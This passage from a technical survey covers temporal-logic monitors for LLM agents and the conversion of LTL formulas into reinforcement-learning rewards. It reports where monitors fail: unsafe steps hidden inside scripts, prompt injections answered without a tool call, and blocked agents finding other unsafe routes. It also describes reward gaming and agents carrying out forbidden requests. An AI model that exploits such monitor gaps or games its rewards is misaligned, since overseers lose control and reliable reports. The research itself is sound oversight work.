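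Most sessions with a tool-using agent end, so the rules apply to a finite trace, as in LTLf. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. For example, if a confirmation must follow every refund, the rule is currently violated after a refund and currently satisfied after the confirmation. The current verdict becomes final when the session ends. Because the monitor can no longer block anything at that point, it reminds the agent of unfinished duties before the session closes.

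A monitor between the agent and its tools can prevent violations of safety rules. It checks each call before execution and can block any that would complete a bad prefix.

### Monitors that intervene

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind called AGENT-C. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Rules can also consult the shop's database, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. For each proposed call, an SMT solver checks whether the trace, including that call, can still be continued in a way that satisfies all the rules. If it can't, AGENT-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. It can backtrack in the middle of a call if the model's weights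 are public, but otherwise it has to prompt the model again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies in this sense, it still complies after any call that AGENT-C allows. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will fulfil its open duties, because the solver checks only that a continuation is logically possible.

They tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules, and utility is the share that it also completed correctly:

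| Model and domain | Conformance without AGENT-C | Conformance with it | Utility without AGENT-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

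They also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these without AGENT-C and in none with it. The main drawback was speed. With Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

Blocking calls can also stop an agent from completing its tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this is a single, unreplicated study. AGENT-C may do better partly because it helps the model find a permitted call. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, utility in the shop was 42% when AGENT-C could backtrack within a call and 37% when it had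 to prompt the model again.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents follow the rules that come with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that vendors supply to agents. A language model translates the written rules into formulas, and an SMT solver checks them against the trace. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, and open obligations at the end of the run.

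One of their examples is a pipeline that processes dashcam video to find moving objects. The agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to mark moving objects, and checks the format of the final file. Each call is acceptable on its own, but the rules require the agent to validate the motion estimate before using it, and it never does. The formula has to link validation and use through a variable, so that validating some other file does not count.

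In 152 recorded runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 runs without violations. A language-model judge that read each whole run found 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. Two systems that judge calls one at a time, as the agent proposes them, found 34 and 40. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call often reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language-model judge performed about equally well. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average, of which the solver took 0.27 seconds. Translating the rules took almost all the rest, and a designer could store and reuse the translation.

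The contracts of Xiao and colleagues have two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. This shows whether a failure lies with the agent or with something it relied on, such as a service that should have supplied valid authorisations. Each part is an LTLf formula, which the monitor updates after every event without calling a language model. They tested their system, ContrAgent, on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out:

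| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 91% | 32% | – |
| With the rules in its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| With a second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| With contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The contracts also kept safety at 98% with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the prompt. The share of permitted tasks completed with contracts fell to 68%, because a monitor cannot make up for skills the model lacks.

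### What a perfect conformance score means

AGENT-C should score 100% by design, as it did, because it lets through only calls that fit the encoded rules. The score is good evidence that the software enforces those rules, whatever calls the model generates. It is much weaker evidence that the agent does its job, since an agent that makes no calls never breaks a prohibition. With AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in every airline task but completed only 44% of them.

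The score also covers only the rules that someone has encoded. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, their contracts caught about 75% of them. Correcting every error in the label that mattered most raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to rules that no contract covered. Encoded rules can also be wrong. One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred because a rule about bulk calendar changes lost the word "bulk" in translation, so it applied to a single rescheduled meeting.

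A monitor also misses whatever does not appear in the tool calls. In one run that VIGIL wrongly passed, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the trace contained only the call to the script. Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Of the attacks that got past their contracts, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent gave the attacker's answer in its reply.

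Low scores need equally careful interpretation. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 never completed a task in all four attempts without breaking a rule, so it scored 0% in all three domains. Nearly all of its otherwise successful runs had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%.

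## How is a formula turned into a reward for learning?

An agent can learn from the formula itself, rather than learning from something else and being restrained by a shield or monitor. Most learning algorithms need a numerical reward after every step, but a formula is only true or false of a whole run. The standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, track the automaton's state alongside the environment's, and give the agent a reward when the automaton accepts.

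For the delivery robot's formula, F delivered ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean), five automaton states are enough:

| State | Meal delivered? | Spill waiting? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 0 |
| B | No | Yes | 0 |
| C | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| T | There has been a collision | – | 0 |

A collision sends the automaton from any state to T, which it can never leave. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in C infinitely often. If the robot spills soup at step 1, mops it up by step 3 and delivers at step 4, the automaton goes through A, B, B, A, C and then stays in C. The robot gets its first point at step 4 and another at every later step.

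As in the corridor task, adding this memory to the state makes the reward Markovian. The policy can then act differently at the same spot, mopping if the automaton is in B and driving on if it is in A. Nobody has to list all the combined states. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that a program can instead update the automaton with each new label.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

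The robot's formula has a deterministic Büchi automaton, but some formulas have none, such as F G parked, which requires the robot to stay parked forever from some point on. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. It would have to reach an accepting state whenever the robot stayed parked long enough. The robot could therefore stay parked until the automaton reached an accepting state, leave for one step, park again until the next accepting state, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this run because it reaches accepting states infinitely often, even though the robot never stays parked forever, as the formula requires.

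*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) was the first paper to use LTL as an objective for model-free learning, according to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023). Sadigh and colleagues used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets (G, B). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. For each pair, Sadigh and colleagues defined a reward that is positive in G, negative in B and zero elsewhere. They trained one policy per pair and then checked which policies satisfied the formula.

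They also stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy also satisfies it with probability 1 when the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The theorem is false. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave two counterexamples. The first is a grid of four cells, which translates into a robot that should park for good at either of two docks and never enter the stairwell:

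(F G dock₁ ∨ F G dock₂) ∧ G ¬stairs

From its starting place, the robot drives to dock 1 or dock 2 with equal probability. If it drives on from a dock, it returns to the start or enters the stairwell, again with equal probability. The right policy is to drive once and stay at whichever dock it reaches. This policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The automaton has one Rabin pair for each dock, so each reward function gives a reward for only one dock. Under the reward for dock 1, a robot at dock 2 receives a penalty at every step and gets a higher return by driving on. Its probability x of ending up at dock 1 satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = 2/3. The reward for dock 2 gives the same result with the docks exchanged. Neither optimal policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

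The second counterexample needs only one pair, with an empty set B. A careful robot always brings its automaton to an accepting state at every second step. With probability 0.6, a reckless robot's automaton accepts at every step; otherwise it ends in the trap state, where the reward is zero. The expected long-run average reward is 0.5 for the careful robot and 0.6 for the reckless one, but the careful one satisfies the formula with probability 1. The reward favours the reckless robot because it depends on how often the automaton accepts, while the formula requires only that the automaton accept infinitely often.

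### Why the automaton may guess once

In the example of the two docks, the designer had to choose a dock before training, but the robot should have chosen only after seeing where it had arrived. Hahn and colleagues let the robot delay this choice by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The first part of the automaton keeps track of the run. The second part contains all the accepting states, and each label there leads to at most one next state. The automaton's only free choice is the jump from the first part to the second.

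For the two docks, the first part is a state in which the automaton waits. From there it can jump to "at dock 1 from now on" or "at dock 2 from now on", and the run fails if the robot later leaves that dock. The learner treats the jump as an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. The robot can now drive to a dock and then jump to the matching state, so it succeeds with probability 1.

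A Büchi automaton that never guesses cannot express F G parked. One that can guess without limit may have to guess the result of a coin toss before the coin lands, as in the example from model checking. Allowing only one guess does not prevent this, because the automaton in that example guesses only once. The translation must also let the agent postpone the guess until it has the information it needs. Hahn and colleagues use a translation with this property and call such automata "suitable". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a more general class, "good-for-MDP" automata.

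### Making payments match acceptance

To remove the effect of frequency, Hahn and colleagues end the run with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition and give a reward of 1 if it ends that way. A run that would otherwise accept infinitely often then receives the reward with probability 1, whether it accepts at every step or every tenth step. A run with only k accepting transitions receives it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). For ζ = 0.99 and k = 5, the probability is about 0.05.

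They prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. How close ζ must be depends on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and on how many accepting transitions a run can pass through before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The learner has neither value in advance. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the guarantee holds for any ζ between 0 and 1.

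A high ζ may be necessary in practice even then. Hahn and colleagues tested a model in which one choice leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, while the other leads through no accepting transitions to a loop that accepts forever. In theory, the second choice scores higher for every ζ. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, for 20,000 episodes. With low values of ζ, it gave both choices about the same score, so the policy mixed them and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. It chose correctly only when ζ was closer to 1. However, a high ζ makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, a run passes through 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives its point.

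Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, spread the reward over repeated visits to accepting states. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and multiplies later rewards by β. Other states give no reward and multiply later rewards by γ. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1. If both factors approach 1, and γ does so much faster than β, the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin call such objectives "LTL-in-the-limit" because they are sure to agree with the formula only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

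### What discounting changes

Suppose a robot can choose between two routes to its goal. The risky route takes 1 step and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise leaves the robot stuck. The sure route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. F goal is therefore satisfied with probability 0.9 on the risky route and 1 on the sure one.

If the robot receives 1 point on arrival, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the sure route is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, so the risky one ranks higher. The two are equal when 0.9γ = γ²⁰, or γ ≈ 0.9945, and the sure route ranks higher above this value. If the sure route took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9995. A designer who does not know how long and how risky the routes are cannot tell which discount factor is high enough.

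The scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues has the same thresholds, because it multiplies the reward by γ for every step before the goal. Hahn and colleagues' payment does not depend on the number of steps, so it ranks the sure route higher for every ζ. Another method, which Jackermeier and Abate attribute to Voloshin and colleagues, is eventual discounting. It discounts only visits to accepting states and not the steps between them. Under this method, the best policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the maximum by at most

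2 · log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. In the example of the two routes, a failed run never visits an accepting state, so O = 0 and there is no shortfall. If failed runs could make five such visits on average, the shortfall at γ = 0.99 could be up to about 0.1.

Eventual discounting, like the formula itself, gives the robot no incentive to act quickly. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in their system and accept that the best policy may be slightly less likely to satisfy the formula. This adds speed to the objective, although the formula does not require it.

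### Reward machines

Formulas about finite runs allow a simpler construction. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a list of formulas, each with its own reward. They translate every formula into an ordinary finite automaton and combine these into one reward machine, which gives a formula's reward whenever the run so far satisfies that formula. The input can also be a regular expression or a formula in one of several other logics, as long as a finite automaton can represent it.

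The machine gives exactly the rewards the list specifies, but the total may not be what the designer intended. If F delivered is worth 1 point, the robot earns a point at every step from delivery onwards. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in a coffee-fetching example by adding a clause to the formula so that the agent is rewarded only once. If G ¬collision is worth 1 point, the robot earns a point for every step before its first collision. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to crash at step 200 still earns 87% of the maximum. Size can also be a problem, since ten formulas with four automaton states each can produce a machine with about a million states.

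A reward machine helps with learning because the algorithm can use its structure. Camacho and colleagues build on a method called QRM, which keeps a separate estimate of action values for each state of the machine. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor while a spill is waiting. QRM can also compute the reward and next machine state that the same move would have produced if no spill had been waiting, so it can update the estimates for all machine states after one move. If the estimates are stored in a table, the method converges to an optimal policy.

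### Potential-based shaping

The robot may still wander for a long time before it earns anything. An obvious remedy is to pay it for progress, say 0.1 points for every metre it moves towards the ward. It could then earn points forever by driving back and forth. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ on states, called a potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ by

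r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies. The robot now loses as much reward by driving away from the ward as it gained by driving towards it, after allowing for the discount. If runs can end, the potential at the end must be zero for the terms to cancel this way.

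Camacho and colleagues compute a potential automatically from the reward machine. In their example, an agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations, and γ = 0.9. The potential is −0.9 at the start, −1 once the agent has coffee, and 0 after either success or failure. Shaping adds the same 0.9 to the discounted total of each of the following three runs, so it does not favour breaking the rule. Stepping on a decoration straight away earns 0.9 points, compared with 0 without shaping. Doing nothing forever earns 0.09 points per step, for a discounted total of 0.9, compared with 0 without shaping. Fetching the coffee in one step and delivering it in the next earns 0 and then 2 points, for a discounted total of 1.8, compared with 0.9 without shaping.

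The guarantee covers the policies' total returns, not what happens during training. An agent that has not yet found the office may learn to step on decorations first, because that reward comes immediately. In tests with three environments, shaping made QRM learn faster in two grid worlds but made no difference in the third environment, the only one where the agent used a neural network.

### Robustness scores and graded rewards

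The robustness score of signal temporal logic, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula, can also serve as a reward. A run that narrowly misses its goal then scores better than one that misses it widely, so the agent can learn even from failed runs.

The policy with the highest average margin may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a cautious policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1, while a bold one has a margin of 1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 with probability 0.2. The bold policy has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.1, but it violates the formula in one run out of five.

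The score also depends on the history, since an "always" clause is scored by the smallest margin in the whole run. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, name this dependence as the main reason such scores are hard to use in long tasks.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* describes quantitative reward monitors, which store the relevant history in registers. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. For example, when a pole is balanced on a cart, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians. As in the robustness score, "and" and G take minima and F takes maxima, and the registers hold the lowest or highest value so far. The reward at each step is the formula's current value multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Once the agent violates a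 safety formula, the monitor replaces all later rewards with zero or a fixed penalty. The number of states and transitions in the monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

In 12 standard environments, the paper compares these monitors with Boolean monitors, which pay only when the formula is true, and with handcrafted rewards. The table gives the average degree of task completion in five of them:

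| Environment | Handcrafted | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car (climb a hill) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi (collect and drop off a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake (cross ice with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, all but Frozen Lake. According to the paper, a simple distance to the goal doesn't account for obstacles in small grid worlds and can lead the agent to the wrong places. The handcrafted reward did better than the quantitative monitor in nine environments. These percentages average over all training episodes, so they reflect the speed of learning as well as the final policy. The measure of completion is graded, and in the cart-pole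 environment it uses the same two quantities as the quantitative monitor, which probably favours that monitor a little.

Graded rewards can also make it worthwhile to stop short. Suppose the value of *delivered* is the share of the route that the robot has covered, and a collision sets all later rewards to zero. A robot that stops halfway never delivers the meal, but it earns 0.5 points per step from then on. If the second half carries a 60% risk of collision, driving on earns 1 point per step with probability 0.4, which is less on average.

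### One policy for many formulas

The methods so far train a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL instead trains a single policy that can follow formulas it has not seen before. During training, the agent receives random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and -1 for touching something it should avoid.

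When a user gives the trained agent a formula, DeepLTL builds a limit-deterministic automaton and searches it for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each path becomes a sequence of the kind the agent trained on. A learned value function estimates how well the agent would do with each sequence from where it is, and the agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state. For example, given (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, the agent can head for the yellow region if blue lies in front of the green one.

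DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on 16 complex tasks in three simulated environments. The success rates of two earlier systems ranged from 7% to 100% and from 0% to 100%. DeepLTL was also usually faster. On one task in a grid of letters, it needed 10 steps on average, while the earlier systems needed 15 and 29. Jackermeier and Abate counted completed cycles for recurrence formulas such as G F blue ∧ G F green, which no finite run can confirm. DeepLTL completed between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many cycles as the only earlier system that could handle such formulas.

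### Learning from failed attempts and from gradients

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) introduces an algorithm that handles a formula's safety requirements and its goals separately. The algorithm finds the automaton states from which acceptance is impossible and turns the transitions that lead there into safety constraints. One network uses the robustness score to estimate the lowest safety margin that will follow each action, and another estimates the reward. The agent takes the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe. To cope with rare rewards, the algorithm also uses hindsight relabelling. If the robot was meant to reach the ward but ended up in the laundry, the algorithm stores the run as a successful attempt to reach the laundry.

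Manganaris and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots: a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. They compared it with a method that learns a separate skill for each subgoal and with reward machines that use shaping. The ranges cover the three robots:

| Task | Automaton-constrained Q-learning | Separate skills | Reward machines with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
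| Two goals in any order | 93–99% | 76–100% | 0–61% |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Repeated loop, avoiding a region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

Without relabelling, the average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The advantage over reward machines may therefore come mostly from relabelling, which the reward machines in this comparison lacked. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin in the safety constraint with a sum of costs, success on tasks with a region to avoid fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The algorithm handles only formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot learn F G parked.

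Bozkurt, Belta and Lin get more information from each run by using a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action would change the outcome. A normal label jumps from false to true, so it has no useful slope. They replace it with a soft label, a probability that rises smoothly as a measurement crosses its threshold. The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and the reward changes smoothly with the robot's actions.

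In one of their examples, a car starts at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate. It must stop for good in a parking area without driving onto the grass beyond the first 10 metres of parking space. Only decelerations between 2.5 and 5 m/s² satisfy the formula, so with ordinary labels the satisfaction probability is flat except for two sudden jumps. Soft labels smooth the jumps, and the simulator provides less noisy estimates of the small slopes elsewhere.

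With this method, simulated agents that had to move a pole through two positions reached an estimated satisfaction probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Even after 100 million steps, one standard algorithm failed in all five training runs and another failed in one of five. On a simulated one-legged robot, the new method passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, while the better of the standard algorithms needed all 100 million. The gain depends on the soft labels. When Bozkurt, Belta and Lin gave the same gradient-based algorithms ordinary labels, the algorithms mostly did worse than the standard ones.

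Soft labels can distort a formula over long runs. If a robot never reaches its goal but the soft label for *goal* is 0.01 at every step, then after 200 steps the automaton is in the state "goal reached" with probability 0.87. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin note that the label has to be exactly 0 or 1 far enough from the threshold, and they rely on computer rounding to achieve this. They also prove a bound on the error, but they assume in the proof that the worst case is misreading all propositions at once. Misreading a single proposition can move the automaton to the wrong state, so the bound looks too optimistic for formulas with several propositions.

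## When can a learner guarantee that it will satisfy a formula?

The theorems about turning formulas into rewards mostly concern the best policy for the reward. A learner that has tried each action a limited number of times may not have found that policy, even with the right discount factor.

The standard guarantee in reinforcement learning is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner can take actions, observe the next state and return to the start whenever it likes, but it does not see the probabilities. After N steps it outputs a policy π. If V(π) is the probability that π satisfies the formula and V* is the highest probability any policy can achieve, the guarantee is

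P(V(π) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a policy within one percentage point of the best. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, so the same N has to work in every environment of that size.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Delivered within 200 steps" is finitary, but F delivered and G ¬collision are not, so no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for either.

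### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments. Suppose that in both, the robot stands at a ward door with two switches. In the first, each press of the left switch opens the door with probability p, each press of the right switch jams it permanently with probability p, and otherwise a press does nothing. In the second, the switches are swapped. The starting state is g, the open door is h and the jammed door is q. The formula is F h.

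In either environment, the robot can satisfy F h with probability 1 by pressing the correct switch until the door opens. If it always presses the other one, the probability is 0. The learner has to find out which switch is which, and the argument that it can't guarantee this goes as follows:

1. Until some press has an effect, the two environments produce exactly the same observations.
2. For any policy, the probabilities of satisfying F h in the two environments add up to 1. The door opens or jams sooner or later, and the press that opens it in one environment jams it in the other.
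3. So if ε is below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both environments. A learner that has seen no effect therefore has at most a 50% chance of being right in at least one of them.
4. The probability of seeing no effect in N presses is (1 − p)^N, so in one of the environments the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

For this to be at most δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p), which is roughly ln(1/(2δ))/p for small p. If p is 10⁻⁸ and δ is 0.05, the learner needs at least 230 million presses; a million would have only about a 1% chance of showing any effect. But if p is 10⁻¹⁰, even 230 million presses have only about a 2% chance of showing any effect. The required N is finite for each p but grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no single N is large enough for every p.

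The same argument applies to the formula G ¬q, "the door never jams", even though its violations are visible. In these environments the door eventually opens or jams with probability 1, so the robot avoids q forever exactly when it reaches h. Every policy therefore satisfies G ¬q with the same probability as F h.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula that isn't finitary by showing that each has a trace that repeats some pattern forever, and that after any number of repetitions a different continuation would change whether the formula holds. For G ¬collision, the robot drives safely round a loop but could still crash after any number of laps. Yang and colleagues label the states so that waiting at g produces the repeated pattern, while one exit continues the pattern and the other changes whether the formula holds. Satisfying the formula then amounts to reaching h.

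Finitary formulas avoid this problem because a very rare transition hardly changes the probability of satisfying them. If the door must open within 200 steps and p is 10⁻⁸, even the best policy succeeds with probability of about 0.000002, so pressing the wrong switch is also nearly optimal.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into a reward with three standard learning methods. In the two-switch problem, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples each algorithm needed for a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number rose steeply as p fell, and a small grid world gave similar results. They describe the growth as exponential, but growth in proportion to 1/p, as in their lower bound, could look much the same. Each value of p was about a third of the one before, so 1/p roughly tripled at each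 step.

### Small errors in the model

At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety formulas. This result is weaker because one unlearnable safety formula is enough to prove it, while Yang and colleagues' result covers every formula that is not finitary. But the paper usefully explains the cause in terms of robustness. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is always nearly the best in the real environment.

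Safety formulas are not robust to small errors in the model. Suppose the robot can idle in either of two modes. One is safe, and the other causes a collision with probability 10⁻⁸ per step. A model that swaps the two collision probabilities is accurate to within 10⁻⁸, but the policy that is best in that model eventually collides with probability 1 in the real environment.

Discounted rewards are robust because distant steps add little to the total. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most 0.0043 points to a total that can reach 100. Suppose the robot at the two switches earns 1 point for every step once the door is open. If p is 10⁻⁸, always pressing the correct switch earns about 0.0001 points on average, and always pressing the wrong one earns 0. A learner can therefore give a PAC guarantee for the reward while outputting a policy that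 is certain to jam the door.

Translating the formula into a discounted reward does not solve this problem. Alur and colleagues prove that if a step-by-step translation of safety formulas into discounted rewards is made without knowing the transition probabilities, it cannot ensure that policies close enough to optimal for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula.

### Finite horizons

A designer can make every formula finitary by replacing "never" and "eventually" with deadlines, but this loses the distinctions between long-run requirements. For example, on a finite trace, G F recharge and F G recharge both mean only that the robot is recharging at the last step.

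The designer also has to choose the deadline, and a longer one takes more data. In the upper bound that Yang and colleagues use, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of samples by 8 to 16, not counting any growth in the automaton for the formula.

### Knowing something about the environment

Another option is to assume a known lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.01 and an outcome has not occurred in 299 tries of an action, the learner can rule it out with 95% confidence. With p_min = 10⁻⁸, it would need 300 million tries.

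This is reasonable for a board game with dice, where the designer can read p_min from the rules. For a robot, p_min = 0.01 means that every event that can happen in a step has at least a 1% chance of happening, but most mechanical failures are rarer than that. Other algorithms need different facts, such as how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, which a designer is no more likely to know.

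The same difficulty affects checking an already trained policy. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that a policy will reach its goal, such as the robot's distance from the ward if that distance falls on average at every step. The paper shows that no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check a proposed one, from samples alone with a PAC guarantee. If the policy passes through a state that it leaves with only a tiny probability, the samples look the same as if it were stuck there forever.

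Akshay and colleagues can learn a certificate when p_min is known. They estimate the transition probabilities, compute the expected time to reach the target from each state, and prove that these times form a valid certificate for the real environment if the estimates are accurate enough. In the worst case, this requires extreme accuracy. If p_min is 0.1 and some state is 10 steps from the target, the total error in the probabilities must be below about 10⁻¹⁴.

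In practice, much less accuracy may be enough. In seven small test environments, the certificate was always valid, although the sufficient condition failed in three of them. In the largest, with 100 states, the error was over 100 times what the condition allows. But each "real" environment was a perturbed copy of the estimated one, so this is better evidence about small errors in probabilities than about transitions that a learner has missed.

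Some algorithms that rely on p_min do not guarantee a particular accuracy in advance. Yang and colleagues mention one for "eventually" formulas that runs for a fixed time, then returns a policy and a bound ε on the policy's shortfall. The bound may be 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### Discounted temporal operators

A designer can discount the logic instead of the reward. In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. For example, F₀.₁ goal requires the agent to reach the goal before a deadline that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step, so after 10 steps on average. One drawback, according to Alur, Bastani and colleagues in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), is that the meaning of nested operators is unclear.

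They use a different logic, based on one by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in which each trace gives a formula a value between 0 and 1. If p first becomes true at step n, F_λ p has the value λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. With λ = 0.99:

| Step n | Value of F_λ delivered if the meal arrives at step n | Value of G_λ ¬collision if the first collision is at step n |
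|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

Alur and colleagues give a PAC algorithm for this logic, but its guarantee applies to the discounted value. A robot that is certain to crash at step 1,000 gets almost the same value for G_λ ¬collision as one that never crashes.

Even a contradiction can get a fairly high value. No trace satisfies G dock ∧ F ¬dock, which requires the robot to stay at its dock forever and also to leave at some point. In the discounted version, a robot that leaves after k steps scores the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. Its best score is about 0.5, which it gets by leaving after 69 steps. The robot has to count those steps, and it would have to count further if λ were closer to 1. The best policy may need infinite memory if a formula uses several discount factors, but finite memory is enough if all the factors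 are equal, and Alur and colleagues can then translate the formula into a reward machine.

### A general condition

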